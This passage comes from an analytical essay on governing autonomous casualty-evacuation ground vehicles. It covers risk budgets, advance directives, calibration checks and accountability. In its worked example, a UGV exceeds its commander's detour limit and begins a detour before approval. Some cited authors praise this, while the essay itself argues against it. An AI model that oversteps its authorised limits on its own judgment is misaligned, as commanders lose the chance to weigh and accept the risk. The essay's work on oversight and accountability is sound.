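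Asking the operator early also helps. In Bush and Wang's simulated relief convoys, the software tracks the chance that each part of the mission *might* exceed the operator's limits, and can ask for help before a limit is exceeded. The UGV in the story had information from the start that debris often blocks the wooded route. It could have asked how long a detour it was allowed to take when it reached the edge of the wood, while the link still worked.

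### Risk budgets

A cap on the danger at each point can rule out a mission whose total risk is acceptable. If the commander capped the hazard rate at 0.010 per minute, for example, the UGV could use none of the three routes, since each crosses some open ground at 0.012. Parimi and Williams (2025), in *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation*, make this objection to planners that delete every risky segment from the map. Their software instead gives a group of robots a total risk budget and lets those with difficult tasks use more of it than those with easy tasks. In one of their methods, the robots in effect buy risk at a shared price, which is set so that demand matches the budget. With a budget of zero, the simulated robots made wide detours, and with a larger one they passed closer to the hazard and arrived sooner.

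Suppose the commander limits the UGV's total exposure to 0.30. By the time it reaches the tree, 25 minutes in, it has used 0.18. The rest of the planned route will add 0.08 and the detour about 0.01, for a total of about 0.27. The UGV can go round the tree without asking, because the total stays within the limit the commander set in advance.

Sharing a risk budget between vehicles needs more care. If one of three UGVs is carrying a casualty and has the hardest route, the software could give it most of the risk. Parimi and Williams suggest lowering the total budget when a plan is too aggressive for one robot, but that also restricts the other two. A separate budget for the casualty would be simpler.

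The software must also keep a running total of the risk it has taken. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) shows how a vehicle can otherwise exceed its limit. Many planners look a few steps ahead, take the first step and then plan again. Suppose the limit for a 45-minute trip is 9%, and the planner looks ten minutes ahead. A proportionate limit for each ten-minute plan is 2%. But the planner could take the whole 2% risk in the first minute, then make a new plan that allows another 2%. Over 45 minutes the risks could add up to 90%, ten times the limit, and the actual chance of loss would be about 60%, even though every plan stayed within its own 2% limit.

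Huang and colleagues prevent this by subtracting each step's risk from the budget after the vehicle takes that step. Every plan must also leave enough of the budget to cover the risk of an emergency stop. If no plan fits the budget, the vehicle stops. They tested the method in two driving simulations and demonstrated it on a heavy truck.

Their guarantee depends on treating a stopped vehicle as safe. That is a fair simplification for avoiding collisions on a road, but a UGV with drones overhead uses up its risk budget even when stopped.

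A budget can also run out when the UGV should keep going. Suppose the UGV had got stuck in the open for an extra ten minutes early in the trip and then freed itself. It would have used 0.12 more and reached the tree with its whole 0.30 used up. But it has survived that danger and the way ahead is no worse than before, so going round the tree is still the casualty's best chance. The UGV should therefore report when its budget is empty, because the trip has gone worse than the commander agreed to, but it should not stop for that reason alone. If the budget is too generous, the UGV may report too late. With an allowance of 1.0, it could cross open ground for 80 minutes without reporting.

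### Advance control directives

Devitt (2023), who introduced the phrase "meaningful human command" that Hepworth and colleagues later adopted, proposes setting most of these limits long before the mission. In an *advance control directive*, a commander authorises what a machine may do when nobody can intervene. The directive is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves.

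The commander prepares the directive with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and experienced officers. They run through possible situations in simulation, slowing down events that are too fast for people to follow and speeding up those that are too slow. The directive describes the vehicle and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can handle, and the missions it may do. It also records the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for what, and what to do with a damaged vehicle. During the mission, the machine compares what it finds with the situations in the directive and takes an authorised action. It keeps a record for the commander to see when contact resumes.

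Devitt writes mainly about weapons but cites searching tunnels for trapped miners as a less controversial use of robots. The directive also has to cover inaction. Devitt asks whether an uncrewed vessel should help a stranded boat if doing so would reveal the vessel's position. A similar question could arise if the evacuation UGV passed a second wounded soldier when it had no room on board.

Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent, advance care directives, is discouraging. These directives date from the 1970s and have helped some groups, such as dementia patients, but there is much evidence that they fail to improve the outcomes that matter. Illness near the end of life changes quickly, and few conversations beforehand go deep enough to cover what happens. Battles are similarly hard to predict. Devitt answers that machines, unlike people, can be restricted to a few planned functions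 and can't change their minds.

This would make a UGV more predictable than the one in the story, which worked out its detour from the commander's intent. But the fallen tree would be a problem if the directive didn't mention one. Even five yes-or-no conditions (a blocked track, a dead link, a worsening casualty, a drone overhead and a low battery) give 32 combinations, and ten give 1,024. A team could write rules for most of the likely combinations, but the rest need a fallback. If the fallback is to stop and ask, the UGV will ask whenever something unexpected happens. A fallback such as "do whatever best serves the mission" would avoid that but authorise almost anything.

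The method probably works best for decisions that recur on every trip, such as what to do when the link fails. Settling these takes time and expert advice, which a commander under fire doesn't have. If they are settled beforehand, the commander's spoken order could cover the casualty, the enemy and the three routes.

### Maps that limit autonomy by place and time

Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, suggests in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) that commanders set limits on a map. They would divide the area into cells, classify the risk in each, and limit how much a machine may decide there during a set period. A drone with a higher safety certification could do more in the same cell. Each drone would carry the map and a clock, so it could switch modes as it crossed a boundary without a communications link.

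Carey is writing about attack drones, where the main concern is the people below. A drone might be allowed to choose targets by itself for an hour in a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, but not in one containing a hospital. Armies already use maps this way for no-fire areas and similar zones. On an evacuation map, the UGV could be free to take any detour of up to ten minutes in the wood, but have to ask before crossing open ground and stay out of a village. This corrects one fault of the 5% limit, which treats a minute under the trees the same as a minute in view of the enemy.

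The system depends on an accurate estimate of the vehicle's position. Without satellite navigation, a vehicle estimates its position from its own movements, and the error grows with distance. If the error were 1% of the distance travelled, it would reach 50 metres after 5 km, which could put the vehicle on the wrong side of a boundary. Carey would not certify a vehicle for any cell where its position is too uncertain. This is cautious, but jamming could then leave the vehicle uncertified across much of the map.

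Expiry is a bigger problem for a vehicle carrying a casualty than for a weapon. When a cell's time runs out, Carey's drones drop to their most restrictive mode until they receive a new map. Suppose the commander opens the wood for 50 minutes. With the dust and the detour, the UGV's trip takes up to 49.5 minutes, which leaves as little as 30 seconds to spare. If it also waited five minutes for an answer, its permission could expire before it arrived, possibly in a place where nobody could send it a new map. The most restrictive mode makes a weapon stop attacking, but it could make this UGV stop with the soldier on board.

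Large cells and long periods avoid such stops but make the map more likely to be out of date. A wood that was quiet at dawn may have a drone team in it by noon, and the UGV would still have the permissions set at dawn. Carey concedes that keeping the designations right as the battle moves "is the real work".

### What vehicles in the field can do

Few ground robots in use today make decisions that would need such limits. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) reports that operators still drive most of them remotely, and that their autonomous functions tend to be for specific tasks. Ihor Shmyryov, who heads the ground-robot department at Ukraine's defence-technology agency Brave1, likewise says in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine Builds Its Ground Robots for the Kill Zone* that the operator steers the vehicle, watches what it does and makes the key decisions.

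Bidochko adds that most supposedly autonomous systems follow set paths or avoid simple obstacles. The head of Ark Robotics says no more than 1% of systems in combat are truly autonomous. This is one executive's estimate and depends on what counts as truly autonomous, but it fits the other accounts. Each additional drone still generally needs another operator.

The operator of a remotely driven UGV would see the fallen tree on a screen and could consult the commander directly. The dead zone would be a much more serious problem. Many early Ukrainian robots had a control range of 2 to 5 km, while evacuation and supply routes now run 15 to 20 km through the most dangerous area. Bidochko points out that when the video feed fails, the robot may be stuck where it is, perhaps in a shell hole or in plain view on a road. Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine’s 25,000 combat robots isn’t hardware*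 warns that a robot doesn't pause "gracefully" when it briefly loses its connection.

Bidochko lists the ability to continue or return after losing contact among current development priorities, along with navigation without GPS. The US Army has set up a unit called Mission Autonomy, whose tasks include autonomous casualty evacuation, although two earlier Army robotics programmes stalled over cost or survivability. Even if a UGV can only continue along a set path or retrace its tracks, someone must choose between the two before it leaves. In the worked example, 25 minutes into the wooded route, that choice matters more to the casualty than all the delays combined.

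## Checking the machine's estimates against what happened

A limit on exposure protects the casualty only if the UGV estimates exposure reasonably well, and a single trip is little evidence of whether it does. If the software gives the UGV a 70% chance of arriving and a drone destroys it, the estimate may still have been right, because it left a 30% chance of failure. Over many trips, though, about 70% of the vehicles given that forecast should arrive if the estimates are accurate. This agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen is called *calibration*.

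### Logging and scoring the forecasts

The software has to save its forecast before the UGV leaves, because anyone who reconstructs it later will already know how the trip ended. The log must also include the assumed enemy positions, the software version and a definition of success. In Hepworth and colleagues' evacuation story, the UGV's log summarises the soldier's initial injuries for the medical team. The same log could hold the figures the commander saw for all three routes.

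The vehicle can check its estimates of travel time and energy use against its own measurements. The estimated risk of detection is much harder to check, since the crew may never learn that a drone saw the UGV and flew on. A unit can count attacks and losses instead. To check the casualty's estimated chance of survival, the unit needs to hear from the hospital whether the casualty survived.

Suppose a unit has logged 100 missions and groups them by the forecast chance of arriving (all figures are invented for illustration).

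| Forecast chance of arriving | Missions | Arrived | Share that arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 34 | 85% |
| 70% | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| 50% | 20 | 7 | 35% |

A *calibration plot* shows the forecast chance of arriving along the bottom and the share that arrived up the side. Perfectly calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. All three points lie below it, so the software overestimated the chance of arriving, most of all on the hardest missions.

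The *Brier score*, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, sums up the forecasts in one number:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the UGV arrives and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 when the UGV arrives and 0.81 when it fails. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score most. The forecasts for the 100 missions average 0.202. If the software had given every mission a 65% chance, the overall share that arrived, it would have scored 0.228. The real forecasts were therefore useful even though they were too optimistic. Lowering them to the shares in the last column would improve the score only slightly, to 0.193.

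The constant forecast of 65% would have been perfectly calibrated but useless to a commander choosing between routes, because it rates every route the same. Forecasts also need to separate dangerous trips from safer ones. The Brier score rewards that separation, which a calibration check alone doesn't measure.

Luck could explain any one of the three gaps. If the 90% forecasts were correct, 34 or fewer arrivals out of 40 would happen about 21% of the time. But all three groups had fewer arrivals than forecast, and if all the forecasts were correct, 65 or fewer arrivals out of 100 in total would happen only about 2% of the time.

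### How many missions it takes

Real records are often smaller than this. Eugene, a company commander in Ukraine's 92nd Assault Brigade, reported two UGVs lost in 60 missions, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Robot Medics of Ukraine's Frontline* (2025). That is a loss rate of 3.3%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 11.5%, so a true rate of 1% or 10% could plausibly produce the same record. Even this interval assumes that every mission carried the same risk and that no two losses had a common cause.

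Suppose an army wants to show, with 95% confidence, that a vehicle will be lost on no more than 3% of missions. It needs 99 missions in a row without a loss, because a vehicle with a 3% loss rate would survive that many only 4.9% of the time (0.97⁹⁹). If the army decides in advance to allow one loss, it needs 157 missions, or 208 to allow two. It can't extend the test after each loss, because every extension gives a vehicle that exceeds the limit another chance to pass. Showing a loss rate of no more than 1% takes 299 missions without a loss.

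The test is also hard for good vehicles to pass. A UGV with a true loss rate of 2% has only a 14% chance of completing 99 missions without a loss.

Comparing two similar routes takes far more data. In the worked example, the casualty's chances on the open and wooded routes differ by only 1.3 percentage points. A unit would need about 21,000 trips on each route to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, and no unit will ever make that many under stable conditions.

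A unit can learn more from each mission by also checking smaller forecasts. If the software predicts the time, energy use and link quality for each of 20 stretches of a route, 60 missions provide 1,200 checks of each type of forecast. These checks are not independent, since one wet night affects every stretch, but they would reveal a bad terrain map long before the losses did. They do little to test the estimated chance of a drone attack, which is the most important estimate in the worked example.

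### Why no single base rate serves

A *base rate* is how often something happens across a whole group of cases. A forecast naturally starts from it, but the Ukrainian reports give very different base rates.

According to the Lowy Institute, one officer's estimate that UGVs fail to arrive four times in five applies only in some conditions. The Insider's *Robots in arms* reports that logistics robots near Pokrovsk survived an average of two sorties. A commander who appears to be the same Eugene recalls, in CEPA's *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine's Frontline*, helping another unit bring a casualty across 1.7 km of open road. The satellite link dropped every five metres, and the trip took two and a half hours. The UGV got through, but he thought 95 out of 100 missions like it would fail.

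Attempts and losses in the rescue of the soldier trapped for 33 days are hard to count. *Ground drone evacuates wounded soldier despite mine blast and UAV strike* (Haladei, 2025) reports that six robots were lost in seven attempts, four of them from neighbouring units. ArmyInform's *Rescuing a soldier on the 11th attempt* (2026) appears to describe the same 64 km rescue, but counts eight attempts by the soldier's brigade before the medical battalion took over, and mentions two lost UGVs. Those could be the two of Haladei's six that belonged to the medical battalion. The loss rate is 86% if six robots were lost in seven attempts, and 55% if they were lost in eleven.

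| Report | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Small Wars Journal | Vehicles lost per mission, one company | 3.3% |
| The Insider | Vehicles lost per sortie near Pokrovsk | 33–50%, depending on whether the two sorties include the last |
| Haladei and ArmyInform | Vehicles lost per attempt, one rescue | 55–86% |
| Lowy Institute | Missions that fail to arrive, in some conditions | 80% |
| CEPA | Expected failures on missions like one difficult trip | 95% |

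Luck can't explain the spread. If four missions in five failed everywhere, Eugene's company would have had about 48 failures in 60, though perhaps not 48 lost vehicles, because a vehicle can fail its mission without being lost. For example, his unit once sent a robot with a hook to tow home a UGV that had shut down near the front. The stories are also not a random sample, since a rescue that succeeds after six losses may be more likely to make the news than one that ends with the soldier's death after two.

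Most of the difference probably comes from the conditions. Suppose half of an army's missions are in quiet sectors with a 3% failure rate and half are in contested sectors with an 80% rate. The overall rate of 41.5% is badly wrong for every mission. Splitting the record by sector, time of day and type of link gives more relevant rates but soon leaves very few missions in each group. With four sectors, day and night, and three types of link, there are 24 groups, so 60 missions give an average of 2.5 per group.

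One compromise is to start from the wider record and let local results gradually outweigh it. For example, the software could count a 10% loss rate in the wider record as 20 local missions with two losses. After five real missions with three losses in a new sector, its estimate would be (2 + 3)/(20 + 5) = 20%. After 50 real missions with 30 losses, it would be 32/70 = 46%. Somebody has to choose how many missions the wider record counts for, and the higher that number is, the more slowly the estimate rises in a dangerous sector.

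### What spoils the record

A longer record helps only if its missions resemble the ones the commander is about to order. Commanders call off many of the most dangerous missions. In CEPA's account, Eugene's team judged an evacuation too dangerous one night and completed it the next. A record of completed trips would include only the second night.

Good forecasts can look bad when a commander refuses the most dangerous missions. Suppose a unit receives 100 requests, 60 on quiet nights with a 5% chance of loss and 40 on dangerous nights with a 50% chance. The software has no data that distinguishes the nights, so it gives every mission a 23% chance of loss, which is correct on average. The commander hears from soldiers at the front when drones are overhead and refuses the dangerous missions. The unit then loses three vehicles in 60 missions, or 5%, and the forecasts look far too high. If engineers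 lower them to match, a new commander who trusts them on a dangerous night will face ten times the stated risk.

If a unit logged the missions it refused, with the forecast and the reason for each refusal, it would at least know how much data is missing. It could also send an empty UGV on a few of these missions, chosen at random, to find out what would have happened. At Eugene's price of about $10,000 per vehicle, that may be affordable, although the unit might need the vehicle for the next casualty.

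Choosing the route with the highest estimate also creates a bias. Suppose two routes each have a true 70% chance of success, and the software's estimate for each is equally likely to be 60% or 80%. The estimates are right on average, but a commander who always picks the higher one will choose a route rated 80% three times out of four. The estimates for the chosen routes will average 75%, while only 70% of the vehicles arrive. Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*. It gets worse as the software compares more routes, and a planner may compare millions.

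Precautions have the opposite effect. Lyuba Shipovich, who leads a Ukrainian project that deploys UGVs, told Small Wars Journal that evacuations need distraction manoeuvres, artillery support and drones. If a commander arranges all three because the software forecast a 40% chance of losing the UGV, and the UGV arrives, the forecast may have been both correct and useful. The software therefore needs to make a new forecast after the commander adds the precautions, and the unit should score that one.

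Enemy action also hides breakdowns, as it does in repair records. In the worked example, the forecast chance of a breakdown on the wooded route is 8.6%. If the danger from the enemy were ten times as high, only about 3% of trips would end in a breakdown, because drones would destroy most of the vehicles first. The unit should therefore compare the breakdowns it records with the number expected over the minutes the vehicles actually drove.

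Old records become less useful as the war changes. Russia watches the routes that UGVs use and, since mid-2026, has fielded systems that jam the frequencies of Ukraine's Starlink terminals, according to Bidochko. A forecast of link failures that was well calibrated in spring could be badly wrong by autumn. The crews have also changed, since the number of Ukrainian units using ground robots rose from 117 to 230 between January and May 2026. Using only recent missions keeps the record relevant but leaves fewer missions to check the estimates against.

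Nearly all of these missions had a human driver, so they are weak evidence about a machine's own judgement. Operator error caused one of the two losses in Eugene's 60 missions. In the Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*, Jorge Rivero describes spending nearly 40 minutes inching a bomb-disposal robot down a ravine in Afghanistan. The robot had four cameras, but none gave him a clear view from above of what its tracks were about to hit. An autonomous UGV wouldn't depend on a driver watching a video feed, but it could misread a ditch that a human driver would recognise.

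An army could test the planning software's estimates before letting it drive. The software would run during remotely driven missions and log its estimates without steering. Comparing those estimates with what happened would show how well the software predicts the outcome of trips along routes that operators choose. The test wouldn't show what happens when the software chooses its own path, such as a detour around a fallen tree.

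### What Ukraine's DELTA system records

Ukraine probably has more data on ground robots than anyone else. In *Robots at work* (2026), Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counts about 112,000 supply and evacuation missions from January to early September, all recorded in DELTA, the armed forces' battlefield-management system. The monthly total rose from 7,511 in January to 25,143 in August. Farrell (2026), in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, reports a further rise in October.

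Units plan missions in DELTA, which then verifies the results, generates a report and awards points that units can exchange for equipment. Units earn 70 to 120 points for evacuating one wounded person, depending on the difficulty, according to the ministry's *DELTA expands mission reporting and result tracking for ground robotic systems*. Early on, the system had verified 4,300 supply missions in two weeks but only about 60 evacuations.

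Since early 2026, a module called Mission Control has replaced two paper reports on drone operations. The ministry's *Two months since the launch of Mission Control within the DELTA ecosystem* describes the module's records of plans and performance for supply, evacuation and other missions. For aerial drones, crews enter the type, route and task, according to the ministry's *Over 150,000 digital reports*.

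This is much of what is needed to check calibration. But the ministry does not mention a risk forecast in its descriptions of the system, and it does not include failures or losses in its monthly totals. The points may also distort the record, because units have to document completed missions to earn them and have less reason to document failed ones. The data would be far more useful for checking calibration if the plan included a risk forecast and units earned a few points for properly documenting a failure.

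Other sources don't establish the loss rate. The Insider cites a count of 207 Ukrainian ground robots lost by 1 April 2026, based on published photos and videos. Bidochko cites a manufacturer who said in late 2025 that a single brigade was losing two to five per day. At that rate, one brigade would lose 207 in six weeks to three and a half months. The loss rate can't be inferred from purchases either, because many of the new vehicles will enlarge the fleet instead of replacing losses. In *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026), the ministry reports contracts for more than 22,000 vehicles since January, about one for every 4.5 missions.

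Even official counts of the enemy's losses disagree. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that the General Staff's separate tally since 2022 was only 3,213. The counts may differ because a robot can be hit without being destroyed, or hit more than once.

### What American testers must check

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, which checks whether they work for their users in realistic conditions. The Department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives guidance on testing during development.

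The manual's strongest protection against misleading results is a set of test data that the developers never see. This set must represent real operations, share no examples with the training data, and include unfamiliar conditions. For the evacuation UGV, it might include missions from a sector and a season absent from the developers' data. The manual also allows synthetic data, such as simulated missions, which can easily enlarge the sample. But if the simulation and the planner use the same hazard rates, agreement between them isn't evidence of how the enemy behaves.

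Testing continues after troops receive the system. Each programme needs a plan for monitoring changes in the design or the environment, and criteria for when to test again. Testers must enable "timely detection of data drift", which occurs when inputs no longer resemble those the software learned from. They must also support monitoring and control in the field, such as automatic alerts and a return to earlier versions or safer modes. Their evaluation also covers people, including whether users can predict what the system will do and notice when it behaves unexpectedly.

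The manual names accuracy, precision and recall as measures of an AI model, but not calibration. Accuracy, the percentage of correct predictions, can mislead when losses are rare. If 3% of vehicles are lost, software that always predicts a safe arrival is 97% accurate, but its recall, the share of actual losses it predicted, is zero. Neither measure shows whether a stated 20% chance of loss should have been 40%. The manual lets programmes add measures suited to the mission, and testers of a UGV that shows probabilities to a commander should add a calibration plot and a Brier score.

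A larger gap is that the manual excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and generative AI, until test methods for them mature. It would not cover a route planner trained by trial and error in simulation, or a language model that turns a spoken order into limits for the UGV.

### When to stop using the estimates

Losses are the clearest warning that a forecast is too low, but they accumulate slowly. Suppose the software forecasts a 3% chance of loss on every mission, and the unit reviews its results after every ten missions, treating two or more losses as a warning. If the forecast is right, about 3.5% of reviews would produce a false alarm. If the true rate had risen to 20%, the first review would catch the change 62% of the time. Waiting for three losses would almost eliminate false alarms, but the first review would then catch the change only 32% of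 the time. When each vehicle carries a casualty, waiting for a third loss could mean another death.

Travel times give an earlier warning because every completed trip adds a measurement. In the worked example, 5% of trips on the wooded route take 95 minutes. If three of the next ten trips take that long, the ground has probably changed, since that would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. The estimates of exposure and breakdown are then wrong too, because both depend on how long the trip takes.

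There can be reasons to doubt the machine's estimates before anything goes wrong. The software may be planning for ground, weather or jamming unlike anything in its records, the unit's workshop may have changed the vehicle's motor or radio, or the software itself may have been updated. None of these proves that the estimates are wrong, but each makes the evidence of their past accuracy less relevant.

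Over 100 or so missions, the unit can compare the software's Brier score with the score from always forecasting the unit's recent average success rate. If the software does worse, its percentages are probably making decisions worse. A good score means very little if a third of missions have no logged outcome and crews are more likely to skip the form after a failure.

The vehicle can stay in use after an estimate is withdrawn. The console could remove all the percentages and still show distances, known enemy positions and the time taken on recent trips, or it could remove only the estimate that failed. If new jamming has made the forecast of link failures unreliable, the estimate of battery use may still be good, and a commander with a bleeding soldier needs to know which estimate to trust.

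## Keeping a named person answerable for the risk

Some casualties will die even when the risk estimates are well calibrated. In the worked example, whose figures are all invented, the soldier has a 58.4% chance of surviving on the wooded route, so a commander who chose it for good reasons would still have to explain a death about four times in ten. The explanation has to cover what the commander knew and decided, as well as what engineers, testers and the software had determined before the commander saw the screen.

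### What accountable acceptance requires

To be answerable for accepting a risk, a commander needs the authority to accept it, knowledge of the risk and how uncertain it is, a real alternative, and enough time to consider that alternative. Someone also has to keep a record.

Authority comes from the rules on who may approve which risks. A medic may understand the open route's danger to the casualty better than anyone and still have no right to choose it. The requirements of knowledge and choice come from philosophy. Devitt summarises the usual view that people are morally responsible for a decision if they made it freely, knew the circumstances and were able to act on it, but not if they were coerced or couldn't have foreseen what happened.

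A commander can know a risk without knowing the outcome. A commander who is told that the soldier's chance on the open route is between 42% and 72% knows the risk better than one who is told only "60%". If the screen doesn't show the range, the commander may accept a risk quite different from the one displayed.

A commander can be responsible for a decision that nobody recorded, but an investigator would struggle to prove that responsibility or judge the decision fairly. Devitt notes that international courts assess whether an attack was proportionate by asking what a "reasonable military commander" would have done. The answer depends on the information available at the time, so somebody has to preserve that information.

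### The route, the dust and the detour

The choice of route comes closest to meeting all the requirements. The commander compares the three routes before giving the order, and the UGV repeats the order back. Hepworth and colleagues describe the commander as having authority over the mission, though they don't say how much risk an officer of that rank may accept. The requirement met least well is knowledge, because the console described in the story doesn't seem to show the soldier's chance of survival or how uncertain the estimates are.

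The UGV makes the second decision, to slow down because of the dust. Slowing down adds 2–3% to the trip time, or 54 to 81 seconds in the worked example, which lowers the soldier's chance by 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points before counting the benefit of raising less dust. The commander accepted this risk in advance by allowing small delays, so the UGV doesn't need approval. It sends a message anyway, and the commander agrees. But the message gives only the reason for slowing down, without figures for the delay or the danger. The commander can't judge much from it, yet the reply could later look like a considered decision.

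The detour is a harder case. The UGV starts round the fallen tree before the commander knows about the detour, although the order doesn't allow one without a report. The commander's "Detour approved" arrives partway through. If the UGV is five minutes into the detour by then, no sensible commander would refuse, because continuing gives the soldier an 83% chance of reaching surgery alive, while going back to the unit and starting again on the open route gives 41%.

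The approval can therefore cover the rest of the trip, but it can't change the fact that nobody weighed the risk of the first five minutes beforehand. The law of agency deals with a similar problem when an agent exceeds instructions. If the person the agent works for knows the important facts, they can *ratify* the act afterwards and are then bound as if they had authorised it. This settles who will answer for the act. A commander could reasonably ratify the detour in this sense, but an investigator should still record that the UGV began the detour before the commander accepted the risk.

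Somebody did make a decision about those five minutes, probably long before the mission. Hepworth and colleagues describe a fail-safe mode that gives the UGV more freedom when it loses contact. An engineer must have designed that mode, and an official must have approved it. If the commander learned about the mode in training, then sending the UGV into a wood with poor reception was a way of accepting the risk that it would exceed its limit. If the commander had never heard of the mode, nobody in command accepted that risk.

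| Decision | Authority | Knowledge of the risk | Real alternative | Record in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Commander | Several estimates, but apparently no chance of survival | Two other routes | Order, repeated back |
| Slowing down | Delegated by the order | Commander told the reason, without figures | Commander could have objected | Message and reply |
| Starting the detour | Not in the order | UGV had an estimate, commander had none | Waiting or turning back | Two messages, delivered late |
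| Approving it | Commander | Length of the detour, mechanical risk, casualty's condition | None worth taking | "Detour approved" |

### Command and control

*Meaningful human control* is the best-known answer to the worry that nobody will be responsible for what autonomous weapons do. It has no agreed definition, but Hepworth and colleagues cite reviews by Ekelhof (2019) and Eklund (2020) that found four common elements. Operators need enough training and clear information. They need a way to intervene and time to use it. The system must be predictable and reliable, and it must be part of an accountability framework that runs from design to disposal.

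The UGV fails the second of these in the dead zone because nobody could have stopped it. Hepworth and colleagues see this as an argument against the standard. Constant supervision needs a radio link that an enemy can jam, and it removes much of the benefit of autonomy. They propose *meaningful human command* instead, in which the commander sets the purpose and limits, and the machine acts within them.

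They also deny that this leaves a gap in accountability. They argue that "a chain of responsibility is always present" because people decide to build, certify and send the machine. This is true in the story, where even the fail-safe mode had a designer. But a chain of decisions doesn't show which person should answer for a particular death. Everyone may have decided reasonably, or the person who decided badly may not have known how others would use the result.

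Hepworth and colleagues place accountability at the level of the military unit and think established rules and doctrine can ensure it. A unit can retrain its people, pay compensation or lose permission to use a vehicle. But it can't be court-martialled, and requiring a particular official to sign for a serious risk would mean little if the unit could sign collectively. Unit-level accountability is more useful as an addition to a named person's accountability than as a replacement for it.

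Campaigners for human control reject the view that command is enough to keep someone accountable. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) states that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control over weapons. The two positions are closer than they seem, because people can exercise control in advance. A commander who limits where a machine may go, for how long and at what risk has controlled it to some extent, even if the radio then fails.

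They do disagree about whether the machine may relax those limits. Hepworth and colleagues praise the UGV for exceeding 5% to serve the commander's intent. A defender of control could accept a 7% detour that the commander had authorised in case the link was lost, but not one that the UGV authorised for itself. The defender seems to be right, because the casualty is no worse off if the commander sets the wider limit before departure, and a named person has then accepted it.

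### Outcomes that nobody intended

Andreas Matthias argues in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines that keep learning while in use can leave nobody who could fairly take the blame. We normally hold people responsible for a machine if they can control it and predict what it will do, but neither the maker nor the operator can fully predict a machine that has rewritten its own rules.

Robert Sparrow (2007) argues in *Killer Robots* that fighting a war justly requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. If a weapon makes its own choices, he says, it is unfair to blame programmers who warned that it might choose badly, or an officer whose orders didn't determine the choice. He also thinks punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. He concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

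People often accept risks without knowing the outcome. An officer who sends out UGVs knowing that 3% don't return has accepted the loss of about one in 33, even though nobody can predict which ones will be lost. Unpredictability alone doesn't remove responsibility if someone knew the probability and went ahead.

This reply works for the casualty's risk on the wooded route, which the commander considered, but it is weaker for kinds of harm that nobody estimated. Suppose the UGV saved two minutes by driving through a yard where children were playing. The commander accepted a chance of losing the soldier, and possibly of drawing fire onto the unit, but did not accept a risk to the children. The engineers were careless if they could have foreseen this. If they couldn't, Sparrow and Matthias would say that the responsibility gap is real, while others might call the harm an accident, as we do with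 some harms caused by careful people.

Matthias's concern applies directly to the evacuation story, where, after the mission, the UGV reviews its own performance to optimise its systems. If it changes how it chooses detours, it will carry the next casualty using software that the testers have not certified. An army could prevent this by holding every such change until somebody has tested it and signed for it. That would slow down learning, which is a disadvantage in a fast-changing war.

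A gap can also arise without any learning. In the worked example, the danger on open ground is the product of estimates of how often the enemy detects the UGV, attacks it, hits it and disables it. Suppose four teams each set one of these estimates 15% too low. The calculated danger is then 0.85⁴ = 52% of its true value. The console gives the soldier a 60% chance on the open route and 58% on the wooded one, when the true chances are 43% and 52%. A commander who follows these figures picks the wrong route, but no single mistake is big enough to blame anyone for.

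The best remedy is probably to make one official responsible for the combined estimate rather than its parts. That person could have insisted on comparing the total with actual losses, even without being able to spot each small error.

### Whether a machine can answer for anything

The table of roles in *Meaningful Human Command* lists the UGV as "responsible for executing" the evacuation. Here "responsible" means having an assigned task, as when a pump is responsible for cooling an engine. Answering for a decision also involves explaining it and bearing some consequence if it was wrong.

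A UGV could provide part of what accountability requires. Its log might show why it took a detour more clearly than a tired soldier could explain it. Engineers can also correct its software more reliably than punishment corrects a person, so if the only aim of accountability were to prevent the next mistake, a machine might meet it quite well. But a dead soldier's family may also want somebody to acknowledge that they chose to take the risk and to accept a penalty if they chose badly, and deleting the vehicle's software would do neither.

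The law holds companies liable even though they can't suffer, so Sparrow's point about suffering doesn't quite settle whether a UGV could be held liable. But companies have money to pay with and directors who can be questioned. An army could attach a compensation fund to each UGV, much like the deposit that Majumdar and Pavone imagine for robots. The fund would help a victim's family, but the army would be paying, and an official would have decided how much to put in it.

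Hepworth and colleagues expect robots to have the equivalent of a rank, to show what they are suitable for and how much initiative they may take. This could help soldiers remember a vehicle's limits. A human rank also makes its holder answerable to a superior, but their proposal doesn't make a robot answerable in this way. A UGV can act under a risk that a person has accepted, but it can't accept the risk in that person's place.

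### Blame for the nearest person

Madeleine Clare Elish is more concerned that the wrong person will be blamed than that no one will be. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator instead protects the technology and its makers, by taking the blame for failures he or she had little power to prevent.

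A 2018 accident shows how the operator of an automated vehicle can take the blame when it fails, and why it is hard to judge whether that is fair. An Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. US safety investigators found that the operator behind the wheel had been looking at her phone, and they criticised Uber's weak safety procedures and poor supervision of its operators. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly at fault, so she wasn't simply a scapegoat, but nobody at the company that had designed her job faced a criminal penalty.

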